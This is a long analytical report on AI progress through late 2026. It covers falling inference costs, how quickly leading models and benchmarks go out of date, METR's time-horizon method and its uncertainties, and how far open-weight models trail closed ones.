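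Hardware may also account for more of the price drop. The 30% figure comes from chips' arithmetic speed, but running a large model also depends on memory and on links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If inference capacity per dollar outpaced arithmetic speed per dollar by the same ratio, the hardware factor would be about 2.5 and the algorithm factor for GPQA Diamond about 1.8. The periods don't match, so these figures only indicate how much the split could change.

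None of these studies isolates distillation, which Gundlach and colleagues count as an algorithmic improvement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists it alongside faster ways of running models and more concise reasoning. It also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Part of the measured fall may therefore come from models that match an older model's score but not its reliability.

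Concise reasoning can make a given ability cheaper even when the price per token rises. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost almost three times as much, and an index of token prices would have shown an increase.

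By contrast, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks after releasing it, without changing the model, so distillation and shorter reasoning can't explain the cut. New chips are also unlikely to have made that much difference in three weeks. The remaining explanations are more efficient software for serving the model, a thinner margin or a price below cost, and outsiders can't tell which is right. Nils Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, argues that investors' money pays for part of the general decline in prices. If so, some of the decline could reverse once developers have to cover their costs.

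### Two cheap models that caught up with flagships

In July 2026, even Luna, the smallest of the three new GPT-5.6 models, offered better value for money than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship. According to Artificial Analysis, all three models moved the frontier for score and cost beyond GPT-5.5's. A customer choosing by score and cost would have had good reason to switch to Luna for tasks it could handle.

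The chart didn't show that Luna was much worse at recalling details from very long texts. It isn't public whether distillation caused this, but Epoch AI's warning would lead one to expect this kind of loss. Reliable recall from a thousand pages may not have become cheaper, even though an average score had.

Cost fell more steeply in the second case. In November, two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score of 57 on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis). On the current index, that is about 94 cents per task instead of $6.24.

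Nearly all of the saving seems to come from lower token prices. Sol's new input and output tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, and its cached input costs a tenth as much. If all the input came from the cache, the tokens Astra used for the whole index would cost about $4,400 at Astra's prices and $710 at Sol's, which is 16% as much. Sol could therefore reach roughly the reported saving without using fewer tokens than Astra. A smaller model, cheaper serving and a lower margin could each explain the low price.

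The equal scores also leave out some differences. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol was two points behind Astra on Artificial Analysis' coding index, and GPT-6.2 Sol later scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol. If those comparisons used the same version of the index, GPT-6.2 Sol was about five points behind Astra, so a programmer couldn't get all of Astra's coding ability for 15% of its cost.

### Did heavier spending buy the recent gains?

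Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks the first generation of reasoning models improved mainly by spending more on each answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, with an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point.

He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different output lengths and used it to estimate what that model would score with answers as short as the older model's. The gap between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain from training. The rest of the improvement came from longer output.

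| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of competition problems, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens, and the customer pays for those tokens at every use.

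Ord's results show how much spending mattered in only one step, from a model that answered directly to one that reasoned, so later gains may not have depended on it equally. Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over 19 months and found that spending mattered most on GPQA Diamond and much less on the mathematics test, the reverse of Ord's order. One explanation is that reasoning raised mathematics scores sharply at a high price, and newer models then achieved similar scores with fewer or cheaper tokens.

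In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord concludes that developers will have to keep relying on ever longer reasoning, because further gains from reinforcement learning will soon take an impractical amount of training. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from training was roughly half as large, so matching the gain from inference would take about 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training.

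Epoch AI replies that these slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. In a separate study at a smaller scale, a better training method more than doubled the slope. That makes the 10,000 figure very uncertain, although it doesn't show that OpenAI or anyone else achieved the same improvement at full scale.

Ord's third argument concerns the price of an AI agent's labour. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human working time that it completes half the time. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, divides the spending needed to reach a time horizon by the length of that horizon:

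hourly cost = spending per task ÷ time horizon in hours.

METR's chart shows how far each model's horizon extends as its budget per task grows. At the cheapest point on each curve, the hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near the end of each curve, where more spending extends the horizon only slightly, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially.

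He also points out that METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an older and more expensive model, so the newer models' true costs may have been several times lower. Without the OpenAI models, there would be much less reason to think that agents were becoming as expensive as people.

Epoch AI objects that Ord compared only models that were among the best available at release, so the comparison leaves out how prices change afterwards. It estimates that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Even if o3 cost $350 an hour, the same work would then reach the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. Ord agrees that costs eventually fall. In practice, they disagree about whether the wait gets longer with each new ability, which would happen only if initial prices rose faster than human wages for the same tasks.

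A rising bill alone doesn't show that AI has become less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from doing a longer task that needs more work. An engineer who charges about eight times as much for an eight-hour job as for a one-hour job is no less efficient on the longer job.

METR's public data can be used to estimate the cost of each AI run, by multiplying its tokens by market prices, and compare it with a skilled person's pay for the same task. Successful runs near each model's time horizon typically cost about 3% as much as the person, and that share didn't rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Capping the spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed progress, and the horizon still doubled about every three months.

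The gap between this result and Ord's comes largely from the budget in his formula. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 when it succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, but it needed a spending limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. The higher limit lets it finish some much longer tasks, which raises its estimated horizon. Ord's formula divides a budget large enough for those long tasks by a horizon of an hour or two, so it overstates the price of tasks of that length.

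The evidence from METR's tasks is against Ord's claim that hourly costs are rising exponentially. OpenAI's 2026 models also fit poorly with the idea that progress needs ever longer output. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 while using 15,000 output tokens per task instead of 16,000 (Artificial Analysis), and OpenAI reports that both GPT-6.2 models get better results with fewer output tokens. Ord's case is stronger for 2024 and 2025, when reasoning models arrived and scores rose as output got longer.

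The 3% figure has its own bias, because it counts only successes, and models probably succeed more often on tasks that are cheap for them. At a 50% success rate, there is one failure for each success on average. Even if a failure cost ten times as much as a success, the two together would cost 33% of what the human work costs.

Checking the work could matter more. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expects the full price of finished work, including retries and human approval, to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to check each attempt at a task that would take them two hours to do alone, and half the attempts fail. Each success then takes 40 minutes of checking on average, a third of the time needed to do the task by hand. Cheaper tokens don't reduce that checking time.

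## How soon leading models and the tests that rank them go out of date

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best public model for about ten weeks. OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, and six days later it shared first place on Artificial Analysis' index with Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken both by late October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Leads this short are now normal. The tests that rank models go out of date more slowly, but few stay useful for more than about four years.

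### How long a model stays on top

The table lists the leading models from August 2025 to December 2026. The 2025 entries use Epoch AI's ECI scores and release dates, and the 2026 entries use Artificial Analysis' reports.

| Leader | Led from | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | New model |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | New model |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | New model |
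| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-June 2026 or earlier | Claude Fable 5 scored higher, but nobody could use it |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 1 | Public release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 4 or earlier | New model and new version of the index |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied | September 9 | No new model; probably another change to the index |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Late October or earlier | New model |
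| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | New model, open only to selected users |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 17 or earlier | New model, still first on December 3 |

Between July 1 and November 17, three publicly available models lost first place after leading for an average of 46 days, counting the September tie as part of Fable 5.1's lead. Including Gemini 4 Carbon lowers the average to 35 days. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) gives a similar average of 41 days. The table has no entries for January to May 2026 and would not show a model that led for only a few days between two reports, so the true average may be somewhat shorter. By comparison, GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days from March 2023.

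But many of these changes in the lead are too small to matter. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points on the ECI, but Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from 148.0 to 152.5, so it may not have been better. Without GPT-5 Pro on the list, GPT-5 would have led for 98 days instead of 61, until GPT-5.1 passed it by a similarly small margin.

In August, Tunguz (2026) counted only the times when the top score on Artificial Analysis' index rose by three points or more. In data from November 2025 on, the median time between these increases was about 3.5 months. At that rate, a customer who switches models only for a large improvement would switch three or four times a year, while one who always wants the top model would switch about nine times.

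The leading company also changes less often than the leading model. OpenAI held the ECI record from April to November 2025 with four successive models: o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. From June 2026 on, every publicly available leader in the table is an Anthropic model, except Astra, which tied for the lead in September. A customer who signed a contract with either company at the start of its run would have had the best model, or one close to it, for months.

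Most customers don't use the leading model. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, 84% of tokens go to models that score more than 10% below that week's best, according to Tunguz. That figure excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, who probably use the top models more.

### Losing the lead, being replaced and being withdrawn

A model usually stays on sale after it loses the lead or its developer replaces it. Three providers still offer GPT-6 Astra, for example, even though Artificial Analysis labels it "deprecated" and now tests it every 18 hours instead of every six. A company whose software works well with Astra therefore has no immediate need to change anything.

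Withdrawal is more serious, because customers have to move to another model and researchers can no longer repeat a test. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it gave new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It has results for o1-preview and one early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks only because it tested them before their developer retired them. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so such models are better suited to research that others may want to repeat.

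Fast turnover also means studies often describe models that developers have already replaced. If the lead changes every 41 days, a study that takes six months from its first test to publication will appear about four leaders later. The routing study by Fowler and colleagues came out in 2026 but tested models available at the end of 2025. Even a quick study can fall behind. Kaliaperumal's review of the July 2026 models came out in August, the month before GPT-6 Astra, and it gives GPT-5.6 Luna's price from before the July 30 cut.

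Testers have the same problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one model takes at least one or two weeks, because staff have to set up the harness, restart failed runs and check for cheating. METR's list of results, last updated in May 2026, had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

How much a study suffers when the models it tested go out of date depends on what it claims. A finding that some model could do a task in March still holds in December if that model remains available, but a finding that no model could do it may well no longer hold. Results about methods last longer. For example, Fowler and colleagues' correction for lucky runs applies to new models as well as old ones.

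### How long a benchmark lasts

Kaliaperumal estimates how long three well-known benchmarks lasted before they were saturated, with the top models too close to the maximum to tell apart.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Early score | Late score | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Understanding short texts | BERT, 80.5 (October 2018) | RoBERTa, 88.5 (July 2019) | About two years |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | GPT-3, 43.9% (May 2020) | o1, 91.8% (December 2024) | About four years |
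| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% (October 2024) | Claude Opus 5, 97.0% (July 2026) | About two years |

Kaliaperumal concludes from three examples that benchmarks now go out of date faster than they used to. Three are too few to show that, and the oldest, GLUE, lasted no longer than SWE-bench Verified.

Kaliaperumal also expected SWE-bench Verified to saturate within roughly a year of July 2026, but it arguably already had. The review treats MMLU as saturated by 2024, partly because four strong models scored within four points of one another. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 scored within 3.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified. Fable 5 had a large lead over Sol on SWE-bench Pro, so the models still differed in how well they could repair software.

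Progress can continue at the same pace while scores hardly move. Kaliaperumal fitted a trend to the odds of solving a SWE-bench Verified task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and found that they grew about 5.8-fold a year. A score of 97% means odds of about 32 to 1. Another year at that rate would raise the odds to about 188 to 1, but the score would rise only 2.5 points, to 99.5%.

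Benchmark scores often level off below 100% because some tasks are broken or have wrong answers in the answer key. Testers then have to replace the benchmark, as Artificial Analysis did with GPQA Diamond in September.

### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in human working time, which is easier to interpret than a percentage on an exam. It can also keep rising as long as testers can find longer tasks. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

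METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours (√(2 × 8)). Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

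Next, the AI model attempts every task several times, using a harness that gives it tools. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(slope × log₂(horizon ÷ task length)).

The symbol σ stands for the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the slope sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Software finds the horizon and slope that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so 16 similar tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones.

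If a model has a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6, a 16-hour task is one doubling longer than its horizon, so its chance of success is σ(−0.6), or 35%.

| Task length | Doublings below the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 86% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 65% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 32 hours | −2 | 23% |

The same curve gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. For 80% success, the value inside σ must be ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, that is 2.31 doublings below eight hours, so the 80% horizon is 8 ÷ 2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours. With a slope of 1.2, it would be 3.6 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot on work that has to succeed most of the time.

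For 99% success, the first model's horizon would be less than two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks and almost no errors in those tasks. METR (2026) gives the example of a test whose faulty tasks keep every model's success rate at or below 98%, which would make every model's 99% horizon zero.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the model's chance can differ widely from one two-hour task to another. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help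 only with that last group.

The professionals in METR's comparison see each task for the first time, as a freelancer would, and an employee who already knows the project might need much less time. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, which can involve unclear instructions and other people. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

Very long horizons are even harder to interpret. Most projects that take people months require collaboration, but METR's tasks don't. If a model had a three-year horizon on tasks like METR's, it would be unclear whether it could replace an employee for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or without any feedback.

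### How models reached the end of METR's tasks

A time horizon also has a ceiling, set by the longest tasks used to measure it. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that would take people eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 had measured human times. The change raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed.

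The next models soon reached the upper end of the new task set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When a model passes nearly all the long tasks, the data don't show where its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

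In March, METR (2026) tested how far reasonable changes to the analysis would move the results.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |

The last result seems backwards, since counting more tasks as solved lowers the model's 50% horizon. The cause is that Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on those, so the software had fitted a flatter curve to allow for the failures. A flatter curve also falls more slowly on long tasks and crosses 50% later. Once METR counted the easy tasks as solved, the software could fit a steeper curve, and the 80% horizon, which is arguably more useful to a customer, almost doubled to over two hours.

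The human times are uncertain as well. METR found that 80% of individual attempts were within about three times the true length of the task, and 80% of expert estimates were within four times. The longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to include overestimates, which would make the best models' horizons look too long. METR thinks correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

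*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) makes a correction in the other direction. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, who would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow, but one that increases with task length would, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data from METR.

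### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the ceiling with a new set of harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

These results don't continue the old series. The 27-hour estimate is little more than one doubling from the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February, about nine months earlier. The increase probably looks small because the February estimate was too uncertain to serve as a starting point and the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, not because progress slowed sharply. If the February figure had been the 7 hours from private tasks alone, the same comparison would give almost two doublings.

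Measuring a horizon this long takes a lot of people's time. One attempt at a 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days, and METR prefers to average several people's times. Human performance is also becoming a less useful standard, because models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

The update also includes work that a program can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

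METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. A few experts' ratings can show that models have improved, but they don't measure how much in a unit like hours.

OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too high. Extrapolating from ECI scores, Naam calculates that the best model in September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' estimates were about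 12 and 9 minutes.

Much of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's longest measured horizon for a public model in November was 27 hours at 50% success. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter, and Opus 4.6's was roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. At that ratio, the best public model would have an 80% horizon of two and a half to three hours, still more than ten times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

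Some of the remaining gap may come from jobs that nobody could do as described, an objection that Naam discusses. If one in five assigned jobs were impossible, even a perfect worker would succeed only 80% of the time, and any real model would have an 80% horizon close to zero. But impossible jobs are unlikely to explain all of a tenfold difference. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The companies' internal figures are probably the better guide for deciding what to delegate, while METR's are better for comparing models over time.

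### Whether progress has sped up

Progress appears to have accelerated in 2024 on both the ECI and METR's time horizons. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, and that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning around the same time, which is a plausible cause.

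It seems clear that progress on the ECI has accelerated, but the size of the acceleration depends on which old model the analyst starts from. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the record rose from 127.3 to 154.0, or about 17 points a year. Measured from Google's GLaM in December 2021, the record had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024, so the pace doubled. Measured from GPT-3.5 in March 2022, it had risen by only about 4 points a year, so the pace quadrupled. Epoch AI is very unsure about the scores of models that old. Its interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, which is wider than the whole rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

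For time horizons, METR gives doubling times for different periods.

| Models included | Old tasks | Tasks from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times are shorter for the later periods with either set of tasks. But for the periods since 2023 and 2024, changing the tasks alone made progress look about 20% faster. The new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5, which made the line between them steeper.

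Each doubling in task length may also not add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

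The best models crossed that easy range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. The choice of unit could therefore explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but not the growth since then. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 3.7 months. The ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 give doubling times of two and a half and six months, both shorter than the seven months of the old trend.

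*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that the straight line on METR's chart follows almost automatically from the assumed curve. Because the curve depends on the logarithm of task length, solving one more long task multiplies the horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. This is a good reason not to read too much into the exponential shape, but it doesn't explain how fast the horizon has grown. The curve doesn't take release dates into account, so if developers had taken twice as long to produce models that solved the same tasks, the doubling time would have been twice as long.

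The latest evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't check that explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

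Public ECI scores provide a check on the speed of progress itself. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166 in October's figures, it rose by about 21 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. Using Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 instead would make the rise almost twice as fast, but Epoch AI had changed its method by then. Both results are within METR's range, though they depend on the disputed assumption that a point at the top of the ECI represents as much progress as a point lower down.

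## How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Nearly all the leading models of 2026 are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters private and customers can use the model only through a service. Open-weight models reach similar scores some months later. From then on, anyone with enough hardware can run a model of that ability, and the developer can't see what people do with it.

### Points and days

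The gap in points is the best closed score minus the best open-weight score on the same day. The gap can also be stated as a lag, which is the time since a closed model first reached the current best open-weight score.

Suppose closed models score 100 on January 1, 110 on April 1 and 120 on July 1, while open-weight models score 100 on May 1 and 110 on August 1.

| Date | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Gap in points | Lag |
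|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 120 days |
| June 30 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 180 days |
| July 1 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 181 days |
| July 31 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 211 days |
| August 1 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 122 days |

The gap in points changes only when somebody releases a better model. The lag in time grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. The lag is therefore shortest when measured on release day, and the average over all days will be longer.

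A tiny difference in score can also change the lag by months. If the August model had scored 111, the first closed model to match it would have been the July model, and the lag would have been 31 days instead of 122.

The speed of the leading models connects the two measures:

lag ≈ gap in points ÷ points the closed leaders gain per year.

On the ECI, the leaders gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 17 a year after. An 8-point gap would be a lag of a year at the earlier rate and less than six months at the later one. The lag can therefore shrink because the leaders have sped up, even if open-weight models are still as many points behind.

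### The gap on December 3, 2026

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model trails by counting the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the Progress Index to the day the open model's weights became public.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had done better. If none does, the lag will reach 120 days on December 30.

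Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1 and 177 days behind on December 3. It scored 323, 14 points below Kimi and 45 below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Because the top score rises in jumps, the lag in days is not proportional to the gap in points. Kimi was 31 points and 93 days behind the leader, and Ergo was another 14 points and 84 days behind Kimi.

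These figures depend on the start and end dates chosen. Ergo's lag starts on June 9, with Claude Fable 5, but nobody could use that model in mid-June. Counting from July 1, when it was available to the public, gives 155 days. Developers may also offer a model as a service before they publish its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Raschka's lag for Kimi K3 is 95 days, but it would be about 11 days shorter if counted to the July 16 release. Counting to the date the weights are published makes more sense for someone who wants to run the model privately.

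Raschka's lags at release don't show a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and the two Kimi models of 2026 were 95 and 64 days behind.

### Why other estimates are longer

Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found that it averaged four months. The gap on the ECI averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

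Epoch AI uses a lenient test for whether an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one. It resampled its benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these versions. When Epoch AI required an outright higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first leader to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was released 153 days earlier. But Kimi K2.6's uncertainty interval runs from 148 to 159, so under the generous rule it may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even a later model. The stricter estimate of six months also fits better with the leaders' recent pace, at which they gain 8 points in about five and a half months.

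In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points. The lag has grown since then, but by less than the two-month difference that the choice of rule makes to the estimate, so the increase is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

The measured gap also depends on the date. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of only 5 ECI points on September 1, when Kimi K3 was still new and two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

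The choice of tests can double the measured lag between the same two developers. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 caught up with it after 130 days on Raschka's index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used different tests, on which R1 still scored 12 points below o1-preview. DeepSeek did not catch up on those tests until it released an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

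Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They conclude that the time halves with every era. In the latest one, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. However, three eras are too few to establish a pattern, and six months is well over half of the previous era's eight and a half. The first closed model of an era is also months old by the time an open-weight model matches it, so matching it does not close the gap with the newest closed models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5.

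Mozilla uses METR's time horizons to estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It assumes that the horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model can. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, the same lag means tasks 2.3 times as long. The difference in capability can therefore grow even if the lag stays constant.

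Lags are often longer on specialized work. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry (October 2026), compares models on the cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mantell and Stewart list a score of 160 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model. They list 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. The leaders in October had 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The lag also includes the time since GLM-5.3 appeared, which was at least eight weeks because Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing the model on August 21.

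Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag, about seven months, on a test of visual reasoning that uses 60 photos of furniture assembly.

### Public and private tests

The lag seems much longer on tests whose questions developers can't see. In a comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks from around mid-2026, open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

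For most of the tests, the method sets a threshold at every five percentage points. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold, such as 40%, and the first open-weight model passing it. This produced about 110 measured lags. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, which is the opposite of the trend Cloutier and colleagues describe.

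The difference most likely arises because developers train their models toward tests they know. Closed developers can do this too, as Anthropic may have done with the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, so the results suggest that open-weight developers either do it more or have less of the other data that makes a model better at real work.

Epoch AI cites the same pattern as a reason its four-month estimate may be too short. Its trial of its own office work also fits this pattern. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the best closed models handled well.

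Training toward tests may not explain all of the difference between the public and private lags, because the private tests differ from the public ones in other ways. All three reasoning tests in the comparison were private, so open-weight models may just be weaker at reasoning. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. Some closed developers may also have seen questions from supposedly private tests, which would make the private lag look longer than it is. A fairer test would give every model public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty. Until somebody does that at scale, the private figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work.

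### A forecast that the gap would close on December 3

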